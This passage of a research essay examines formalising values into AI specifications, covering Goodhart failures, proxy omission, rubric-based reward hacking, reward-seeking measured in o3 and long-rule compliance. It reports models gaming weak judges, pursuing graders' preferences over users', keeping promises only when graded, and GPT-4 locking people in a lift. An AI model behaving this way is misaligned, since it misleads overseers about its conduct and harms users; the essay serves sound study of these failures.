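Companies already sell this kind of translation. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn written policies into formal rules, and *VERAFI* (2025) explains that the underlying method also keeps an ordinary-language version of each rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system for controlling AI agents. A conventional program checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A language model checks whether the rules have the right meaning, which the conventional program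 can't do.

Mistakes in public benefits can leave people without food or medical care. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, tested language models on the eligibility rules for food assistance and Medicaid in seven US states. The models did better with simple rules and detailed prompts, but needed outside knowledge and human oversight when the logic was complex. The experiments began in 2024 and used GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better.

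### Three checks on a short rule

No program can compare a specification directly with the sentence it came from because, as *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out, ordinary language has no formal definition. The available checks all compare something else. Suppose the charity's manager writes:

*Don't deliver cooked food to a site without a refrigerator unless the staff will serve it within two hours.*

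Let *F* mean that the site has a refrigerator, *t* the number of minutes the food has already been out of cold storage when it arrives, and *s* the number of minutes from arrival to serving. Two AI drafts interpret the two hours differently:

- Draft A allows a delivery if *F* is true or *s* ≤ 120.
- Draft B allows a delivery if *F* is true or *t* + *s* ≤ 120.

The first check is to translate a draft back into words. Both drafts could come back as "deliver cooked food only to sites that have a refrigerator or will serve it within two hours". The manager would then approve either one, because that sentence is as ambiguous as the original. This check would catch a reversed exception only if the translation back is accurate. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide the original error, for instance if the model writes a likely rule instead of the one in the draft. A translator that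 follows fixed rules couldn't make that kind of guess.

The second check uses a solver to look for a case where the drafts differ. The case must involve a site without a refrigerator where *s* ≤ 120 but *t* + *s* > 120, such as *t* = 90 and *s* = 60.

| Delivery | Draft A | Draft B | What the manager wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refrigerator, 20 minutes in the van, served after 30 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
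| No refrigerator, 90 minutes in the van, served after 60 | Allow | **Forbid** | Forbid |
| No refrigerator, 20 minutes in the van, served tomorrow | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Refrigerator, five hours in a hot van | Allow | Allow | **Forbid** |

In the second row, the manager has a concrete question to answer, and the answer is draft B. The solver also has no incentive to influence that answer, unlike the AI in Armstrong's example, which had a reason to influence what people told it.

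The third check is to have AI write many drafts independently and see how often they agree. If six of ten drafts match A and four match B, the rule is probably ambiguous, and someone should ask the manager. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used this approach on requirements for medical devices and found that it exposed ambiguity, and that concrete counterexamples gave the most useful information for repairs. But if all ten drafts count the two hours from arrival, the check finds nothing. Amrollahi and colleagues say their own method has the same weakness, because a condition that the first translation drops can stay missing in the second. Using different models provides limited help, since their errors tend to be correlated.

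All three checks miss the problem in the last row. Both drafts allow chicken that has spent five hours in a hot van, as long as the site has a refrigerator. The manager's own sentence allows it too, so even a perfect translation of that sentence would be wrong.

To find this kind of gap, people need to see what a rule allows, including cases that every draft handles the same way. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that does this for cloud access policies. The tool works out which requests a policy permits and describes them in readable form. If a language model's simpler description isn't accurate enough, the tool uses the formally derived one. In a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. A manager who read "any site with a refrigerator, however long the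 food has been warm" would probably spot the problem. However, a complete description of a large specification might be too long for anyone to read.

### Why mathematics gives more feedback than values do

A mistranslated theorem is often false, and a computer may be able to show this. The set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the faulty translation, so if the textbook is right, the translation must be wrong. Lean can also prove that two translations are equivalent even when they look different. It did so for nine pairs that GPT-5.2, acting as judge, had graded differently, which showed that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent without relying on another judge.

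A mistaken value criterion usually isn't false in this sense. A rule that sends chicken to the shelter contains no contradiction, and a solver can't detect that it is bad unless someone has given it a rule against spoiled food. The charity does get feedback when people fall ill or drivers quit, but only after the harm. Some errors produce no feedback. For example, the charity may use a formula for years without hearing a complaint, even though it neglects people whom the charity has never met.

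Even in mathematics, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the cases in Zhang and colleagues' random sample. People would probably agree less about whether a formula captures what "need" means. Success with theorems is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can formalise a rule whose terms everyone understands the same way, such as a temperature limit, but weak evidence that it can formalise a criterion that people have never stated clearly.

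### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test the checks by planting faults in specifications based on real policies. Some would be translation errors, such as a dropped exception, and others important conditions missing from the policy itself. Staff who know the work but not formal logic would look for the faults, with and without the checking tools. If they found nearly all faults of both kinds without too many false alarms, people could rely much less on the first AI's judgement. If they found the translation errors but not the missing conditions, better translation would do little to solve the main problem.

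The claim that rough alignment corrects itself needs a longer experiment. Researchers could train several small models with known errors in their goals and let each help to train its successor over several generations. Some models would have a mistake in the details, such as too little weight on poverty, while others would have the wrong target, such as approval instead of good results. The researchers would measure both kinds of error against a standard that the models never see. Christiano's argument would gain a lot of support if even the models with the wrong target produced successors that were closer to the right one. Relying on each model to help train the next would look dangerous if those successors moved further away while still reporting progress. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, has complained that essentially no empirical work has tested even that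 proposal.

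## Whether a formalised criterion survives being optimised

Suppose the charity's specification has passed every check but still contains a small mistake. A dispatcher who follows it by hand will occasionally send food to the second-best site. An AI that compares millions of plans will tend to pick plans whose scores the mistake inflates most. A specification can therefore be accurate enough for a person to use and still be unsafe to optimise hard.

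In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law. Each is a way that a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, can fail. The charity examples are invented.

- *Regressional*: published poverty rates contain random errors, so the areas at the top of the list are partly those whose errors happened to be large.
- *Extremal*: the poverty rate tracks need across most of the city, but the highest rate belongs to a district of students with low incomes and well-off parents.
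- *Causal*: shelters that file their reports on time also waste less food, but making every shelter file on time doesn't reduce waste.
- *Adversarial*: recipients learn the formula and report whatever raises their score.

### Why the best-scoring plan is partly the luckiest

The regressional form is the simplest to derive. Let *V* be a plan's true value and *E* an unrelated error, both measured from their averages. The plan's score is:

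*S* = *V* + *E*

If *V* and *E* follow the same distribution, nothing distinguishes them within the sum, so on average each supplies half of it. A plan that scores 40 points above average is then only 20 points better than average. When both follow bell curves but one varies more than the other, the general rule is:

expected *V* = *S* × variance of *V* ÷ (variance of *V* + variance of *E*)

Suppose the value and the error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI picks the plan with the highest score. In the last column, one plan in 1,000 also has a data-entry mistake that adds 1,000 to 10,000 points to its score.

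| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with rare large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 0 |

With ordinary errors, the charity gets half of what the score predicted, but comparing more plans still helps. With rare large mistakes, comparing more plans helps at first and then does harm. Among 10,000 plans, at least one almost certainly contains a data-entry mistake, and that plan gets the top score whether or not it is good. The size of the rarest errors matters much more than the typical size. This makes the problem hard to catch by testing a specification, because a formula that scores 999 plans in 1,000 sensibly would pass most tests.

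### What happens to whatever the specification leaves out

A specification can also fail without any random error, by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which a person values several attributes but the AI's proxy includes only some of them. For a content recommender, these attributes might include revenue, quality, diversity and effect on community well-being.

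In their example, the true value is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
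| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI improves the outcome, because too few resources had gone to revenue and quality. It then keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until none are left, and the outcome is worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen with any fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. However low a level of true value one names, optimisation eventually pushes the world below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem has several conditions:

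- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy always rises with each attribute it mentions.
- More of any attribute uses up resources, so the AI can't increase everything forever.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level *u*, the feasible states with a true value of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.
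- The AI keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the third condition. The condition that the proxy always rises is the easiest to avoid. A bounded specification such as "rescue at least two tonnes" falls outside the theorem because its score stops rising once the AI meets the target. The theorem doesn't predict how soon the harm begins, which could matter more in practice than what happens in the limit.

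Getting a weight wrong can be far less serious than leaving something out. If the proxy in the example includes all four attributes but counts revenue double, the AI ends with a true value of 18.9 out of a possible 20. This lends some support to Russell's view that a near miss does little harm, at least when the proxy leaves nothing out and returns diminish.

### What happens when developers train against a proxy

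Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the rise and fall in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. When they simply generated many answers and kept the one that scored best, the true score followed a curve of this form:

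true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Developers now often train models on rubrics. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is close to a small version of the two-stage plan, especially when another model wrote the rubric.

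Rubric training improves models up to a point. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46% by step 600.

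A constant bias in the stronger judge couldn't explain why the two curves moved apart. Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned templates. Many rubrics contain a criterion such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking that call for different repairs. One is a judge that misapplies the rubric. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, they counted a credit as false if a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected it. With a weak judge, the share of false credits in medicine grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer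 met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a required claim.

The other cause is the rubric itself, and a better judge doesn't remove it. The three frontier models preferred the model trained with the strong judge over the original on 86% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. Training had made answers more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less accurate.

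About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Conciseness was in effect an omitted attribute, and it suffered most. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and all their judges were AI models, but the pattern is what we would expect from the theorem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the answer should advise seeing a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding a stock disclaimer, without any real reasoning about safety.

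Several changes reduce the problem. A stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science. Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick worked every time. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the science score from 50% to 57% and the medical score from 28% to 30%. Peak scores barely changed, and scores still fell afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with ordinary programs where possible and showing the judge only the evidence it needs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions rubrics that change during training and criteria that penalise bad behaviour.

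Developers can also stop training early if they can tell when to stop. The training score doesn't show this, because under the weak judge it was still rising at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that costs less than a panel of frontier models. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

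These experiments mostly used small models, and their judges were often far weaker than the best available. Better judges should delay the decline. But developers have to grade every answer at every training step, so they will always be under pressure to train with a judge that needs less compute than the one used for the final evaluation.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Training on a specification can also teach a model to pursue a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that aims to serve the user and one that aims for a good grade act alike whenever the grader rewards good service.

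The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one version, the grader favoured list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in the programming language Python), while users preferred ordinary loops. The other version reversed the two. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader opposes them

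If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient.

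In a second test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't complete without it. What the model thought the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. A model could therefore appear honest in an evaluation only because it has inferred that someone is grading honesty.

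The method seems to measure something real. A model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. But the trend may not be universal. vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and didn't find the effect. One company's training run and one student project are too little evidence to show how common reward-seeking is.

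One reason for the difference might be how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains for 1,000 steps in a single environment, a habit that works only there can benefit from all 1,000. If those steps are spread over 100 environments, each local habit gets only ten steps of practice, but the habit of working out what the grader wants still gets 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such arguments on real models.

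If variety has this effect in real systems, it is a problem for the two-stage plan. Developers would want to train an AI on a broad criterion in many situations, so that it learns to apply the criterion everywhere. Training in such varied situations could instead teach it to pursue the grade, and improving the specification wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

### Whether slightly wrong values are disastrous

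Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. An AI whose values were right except that they left out boredom, for example, might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated for ever. An AI whose values left out consciousness might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

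In an essay on trust and control in the age of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for this claim is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong standard may agree closely with the true one on familiar options, but an extremely powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong standard is no better, by the true one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to anyone.

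Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that the small errors in Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific. They remove an entire dimension of value, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies do, and the example with the doubled weight suggests that other errors can do much less harm.

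Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument would apply to people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life inside a machine that simulates one. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices, but taken to the extreme, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values is disastrous, nobody should trust anyone else's values with the future, or even their own after a book has changed their mind.

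Carlsmith describes the claim that people would converge if they reflected for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. This is a problem for the first view, which relies on reflection to produce the criterion. Even a flawless formalisation of one person's values might be slightly wrong for everyone else.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts Yudkowsky's claim for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but argues that developers shouldn't build them. Developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist correction. These refusals concern the AI's own actions, so they don't require a perfect idea of a good future. They only have to work in the situations the AI meets, just as a program that recognises cats can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture.

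This seems right for AIs that help with particular tasks, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that any error is fatal. But it doesn't rescue the most ambitious version of the two-stage plan, in which an AI formalises everything people value and then maximises it. Carlsmith also admits that an AI with some long-term goals might look for harmful strategies that its rules don't quite forbid.

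### Limiting the optimisation or correcting it

One way to avoid the extremes is to stop choosing the highest-scoring action. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser*, which starts with a range of actions that people might ordinarily take, ranks them by the specification, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose dispatchers would write 10,000 different delivery plans, all equally likely, and exactly 10 of them contain the large data-entry mistakes described earlier.

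| The AI picks at random from | Chance of a plan with a mistake | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All the plans | 0.1% | 0 |
| The best 10% | 1% | 12 |
| The best 1% | 10% | 17 |
| The best 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantiliser with *q* = 1% makes any one plan at most 100 times as likely as it was among the dispatchers. This gives a general guarantee:

expected harm ≤ expected harm of an ordinary plan ÷ *q*

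The guarantee holds for any kind of harm, even one the specification doesn't mention, so nobody has to find the specification's mistakes first. But it depends on the ordinary plans being safe. If one in a million would cause a catastrophe, choosing from the best thousandth could raise the risk to one in a thousand, and the AI may make thousands of choices. A quantiliser also can't do much better than the best people might have done anyway. That is fine for deliveries, but a developer who wants new science from an AI, or who has competitors, will be tempted to lower *q*.

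The other approach is to correct the specification during use. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifications to contracts. Economists accept that complete contracts are usually impossible, and that parties may therefore sign an incomplete one and plan to renegotiate it when they know more. Assistance games build a similar idea into the AI.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can correct the AI by giving it a proxy at each step, made up of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and quality at first. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally, so the person should stop the AI or change the proxy. Each step is sure to help if the AI moves slowly enough for the person to react, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere with the corrections.

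The middle condition is stronger than it sounds. Without it, an AI could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also notice what the proxy omits, and some omissions never lead to a complaint. Alternatively, the AI could leave everything the proxy omits unchanged. In the model, every gain on the proxy is then a real gain. In practice, someone would have to prevent changes to many things that nobody has listed.

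### Experiments that could decide it

The dispute over fragility mixes up how large an error is, what kind it is and how hard the AI optimises, but researchers could vary these separately. They could write a detailed criterion for an invented city, hide it from AI models, and have the models formalise it from interviews with people who know it. They would then add different kinds of error to the formalised criteria, such as wrong weights and missing attributes, and have increasingly capable AIs optimise for each version. If even small errors in the weights eventually destroyed most of the true value, Yudkowsky's claim would look much stronger. If only missing attributes did so, and better interviewers missed fewer of them, the plan would mainly need good ways to find omissions. The most important thing to test is whether improving formalisation delays the loss of true value more than improving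 optimisation hastens it.

Carlsmith's question about people needs a different experiment. An AI could formalise the values of several volunteers and design a city for each of them, first with modest changes and then with extreme ones. If the volunteers liked each other's modest cities but hated the extreme ones, small differences between people would matter as the fragility argument predicts.

To study reward-seeking, developers could train copies of one model with the same computing power and specification, but give some a wider variety of tasks, and measure the grader gap throughout training. If the gap grew with task variety in several companies' models, a better specification alone would not make the second stage safe.

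## What happens as the criterion gets longer

Most of the failures so far came from something the specification left out, and the obvious remedy is to add it. The food charity adds a rule about refrigerators, then one about hot vans, then one about drivers' hours. After a few years, its one-sentence instruction could become a list of 100 rules. Whether this works depends on how long the full criterion would be and whether an AI can follow a document of that length.

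In computer science, the *description length* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first million digits of pi have a short description because a few lines of code can calculate them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Yudkowsky has long claimed that human values have no short description, so no single principle, such as maximising happiness, would produce them. People care about friendship, fairness, novelty, honesty and much else, and there is no reason evolution would have made all of these follow from one formula. This claim is separate from the claim that value is fragile, since values could need a long description that still tolerates small errors.

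There may also be a limit to how long the criterion needs to be. One participant in the debate over Barnett's argument pointed out that Yudkowsky traced human values back to the genome, in which case they can't be much more complex than the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The participant estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times bigger, which leaves plenty of room for a good account of what people value. The limit is rough, because people also learn values from each other.

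### A short pointer to something long

Supporters of the first and third views can reply that nobody has to write the description out, because a pointer to human values may be far shorter than the values. Let *K*(*V*) be the description length of the values *V*, and let *D* be some large body of information, such as a language model. *K*(*V* | *D*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when it can look things up in *D*. Then:

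*K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(*D*) + *K*(*V* | *D*) + a small constant

The values haven't become any simpler, since the right-hand side includes all of *D*. But if somebody has already built *D*, people only have to write the last part, which might be one sentence. Barnett similarly argued that the important change was having an explicit representation of human values that developers can easily use in training, in reply to people who took the argument to be that those values are simple.

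The meaning of the pointer then depends on *D*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and observes that a model told to do what is good for humanity fills in the meaning from its training data. The same sentence could therefore point to something different in a model trained on different texts. The pointer must also pick out the right thing within *D*, and brevity does not favour "what people value" over "what people would approve of".

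A short criterion can still work surprisingly well. In a 2023 comparison that Caputo discusses, researchers trained models on a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models avoided many harms that nobody had listed, but detailed constitutions gave finer control over specific harms.

### What models do with a long list

A charity that doesn't trust the pointer will write rules instead. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules. Every list contained a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rules, out of 160 essays for each model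 and list length.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

Presenting the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table didn't prevent the collapse. Moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

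None of these was its developer's strongest model, and stronger ones would probably handle longer lists. The rules were also arbitrary, so a model couldn't infer a missed one from its purpose, as it might with a rule about refrigerators. Every rule applied to every essay, whereas most of the charity's rules wouldn't matter for any one delivery.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured more precisely how extra rules reduce accuracy, though only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each rule was an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no two rules conflicted. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if every word in the text needed replacing. Each time the list doubled in length, the odds of a correct replacement fell by about 35%. The model did worst on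 rules late in the list, and its odds of applying rules 65 to 128 correctly were about a third of its odds for the first rule. So even when rules don't conflict, adding more can make a model less reliable on each one.

A third of the answers also lost their place in the text, but this depended on the text's length and the number of words to replace, not on the number of rules.

### Following each rule and following all of them

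A model can have an excellent record on every rule and still break at least one of them most of the time. Suppose it follows each of 100 rules 99% of the time, and its failures are independent. The chance that it follows all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To follow all 100 rules 95% of the time, an AI would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time. The next table extends this to 405 rules, the number that *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) extracts from OpenAI's Model Spec.

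| How often the model follows each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 40 | All of 100 | All of 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 67% |

Independence is only a convenient assumption. If all the failures happen in the same 1% of answers, the other 99% are perfect. If instead every answer breaks exactly one of the 100 rules, and each rule is broken equally often, the model still follows each rule 99% of the time but never gives a perfect answer.

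A longer list gives a model more chances to fail and can also make each rule harder to follow. An earlier experiment that Kutomanov reviews shows both effects. GPT-4o followed a single instruction about the form of its answer 94% of the time. At that rate, about 54% of its answers to a list of ten instructions would have followed all ten. With ten instructions, however, it followed each one only 85% of the time, and 21% of its answers followed all ten, close to the 20% expected if failures were independent. Eliav's results fit the same pattern. If Sonnet 5 had been as reliable on each rule with 40 rules as it was with ten, about 77% of its essays would have followed every rule, but only 24% did.

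Some of this decline comes from the task, since rules about the same text restrict each other. Kutomanov mentions a limit on the length of lines of code. Two models followed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% and 20% of the time when researchers added five other style rules.

If a program can check the rules, the model can try again when it breaks one. With 40 rules, ten independent attempts by Sonnet 5 would include a perfect essay about 93% of the time. With 80 rules, none of its 160 essays was perfect, so the model would have to repair its drafts instead of starting over. The charity could have the model retry or repair plans that break limits on temperature or driving hours, but no simple program can check whether a plan sends food where need is greatest.

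Which figure matters depends on the consequences of breaking a rule. If breaking any of the rules could make someone ill, the charity should care about the chance of following them all, but if most of the rules concern the layout of the drivers' instructions, the average rate is a better guide.

### Whether models follow their developers' documents

Developers put instructions in prompts but also train their models on specifications, and this training might make a long document easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested this with OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They used language models to extract individual rules and kept those that a model could obey or break in a single response. Each rule had four tests: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

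The next table covers only firm requirements, such as those containing the word "must", in the document from each model's own developer.

| Model | Document | Tests failed | Rules failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model Spec | 36% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic's constitution | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's constitution | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o passed nearly two thirds of its tests but broke most of the rules at least once. It broke fewer than the 83% or so expected if its failures had been independent, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular rules. Haiku's perfect record covers only 88 tests. Across all the documents in the study, which also included financial regulations, Haiku complied fully in all four tests for just 59% of the rules, Sonnet for 58% and GPT-4o for 28%.

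The difference between the companies is smaller than it looks in the table. Every model, including those from Google and Meta, scored higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, so Anthropic's rules seem easier to follow. GPT-4o is also 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec in the study. The two Claude models failed about 19% of the tests on the Model Spec's firm requirements. On a smaller set of these tests, GPT-4o failed 42%, the newer GPT-5.5 failed 32%, and the Claude models failed 22% and 23%.

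The exact percentages are uncertain. When Rhodes and Singer had other models judge a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Their extraction method also tended to drop qualifications from rules, which makes models look worse. In an earlier test, *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic's models scored 0.82 for following their own developer's document, OpenAI's 0.76 and Google's 0.64, each judged by a model from the same developer. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of length, because the documents differ in many other ways.

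*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives a more specific reason to worry about long documents. Models first learned from documents about a charter with seven clauses, then from example answers that involved only five of them. They followed those five about as well as possible. For the other two, learning from the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. So the documents made models follow clauses without examples more often, but not reliably. As a specification grows, developers need more examples to cover it, and they are more likely to leave some clauses without any.

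### Conflicts multiply faster than rules

A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 4,950 for 100 rules and 81,810 for the 405 in the Model Spec. Most pairs will never matter in the same conversation, but nobody can read them all to find the ones that do.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a *chain of command* as the company's main way to resolve conflicts between instructions. This helps when one instruction has more authority than another. However, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* puts 190 of the 405 rules at the highest of five levels of authority. In about a third of all pairs, both rules are at the same level, so authority alone can't resolve a conflict between them.

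Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts by experiment. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, picked pairs at random, and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and an AI rated how strongly each answer favoured each value. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

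The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed, and on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most. If very different answers to a request all break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For example, some requests for information are slightly risky but could have a legitimate research purpose. Refusing breaks the principle of assuming best intentions, and helping breaks a safety restriction. But all five models can also fail because they share a weakness, so the 9.7% figure doesn't measure how often the specification contradicts itself.

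The three AI models that judged compliance often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because of the omissions. When a single objection was enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%.

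Sometimes the specification allowed too much. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered nothing, but every answer passed. A longer specification could require models to suggest safer options, but the added rule might conflict with the rest.

### Borrowing from the courts

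Courts have centuries of experience with readers who disagree about what a rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies some of the courts' methods to AI. It begins with an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told of a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. Later, under the same law, it changed its view of what counted as harm and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

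He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

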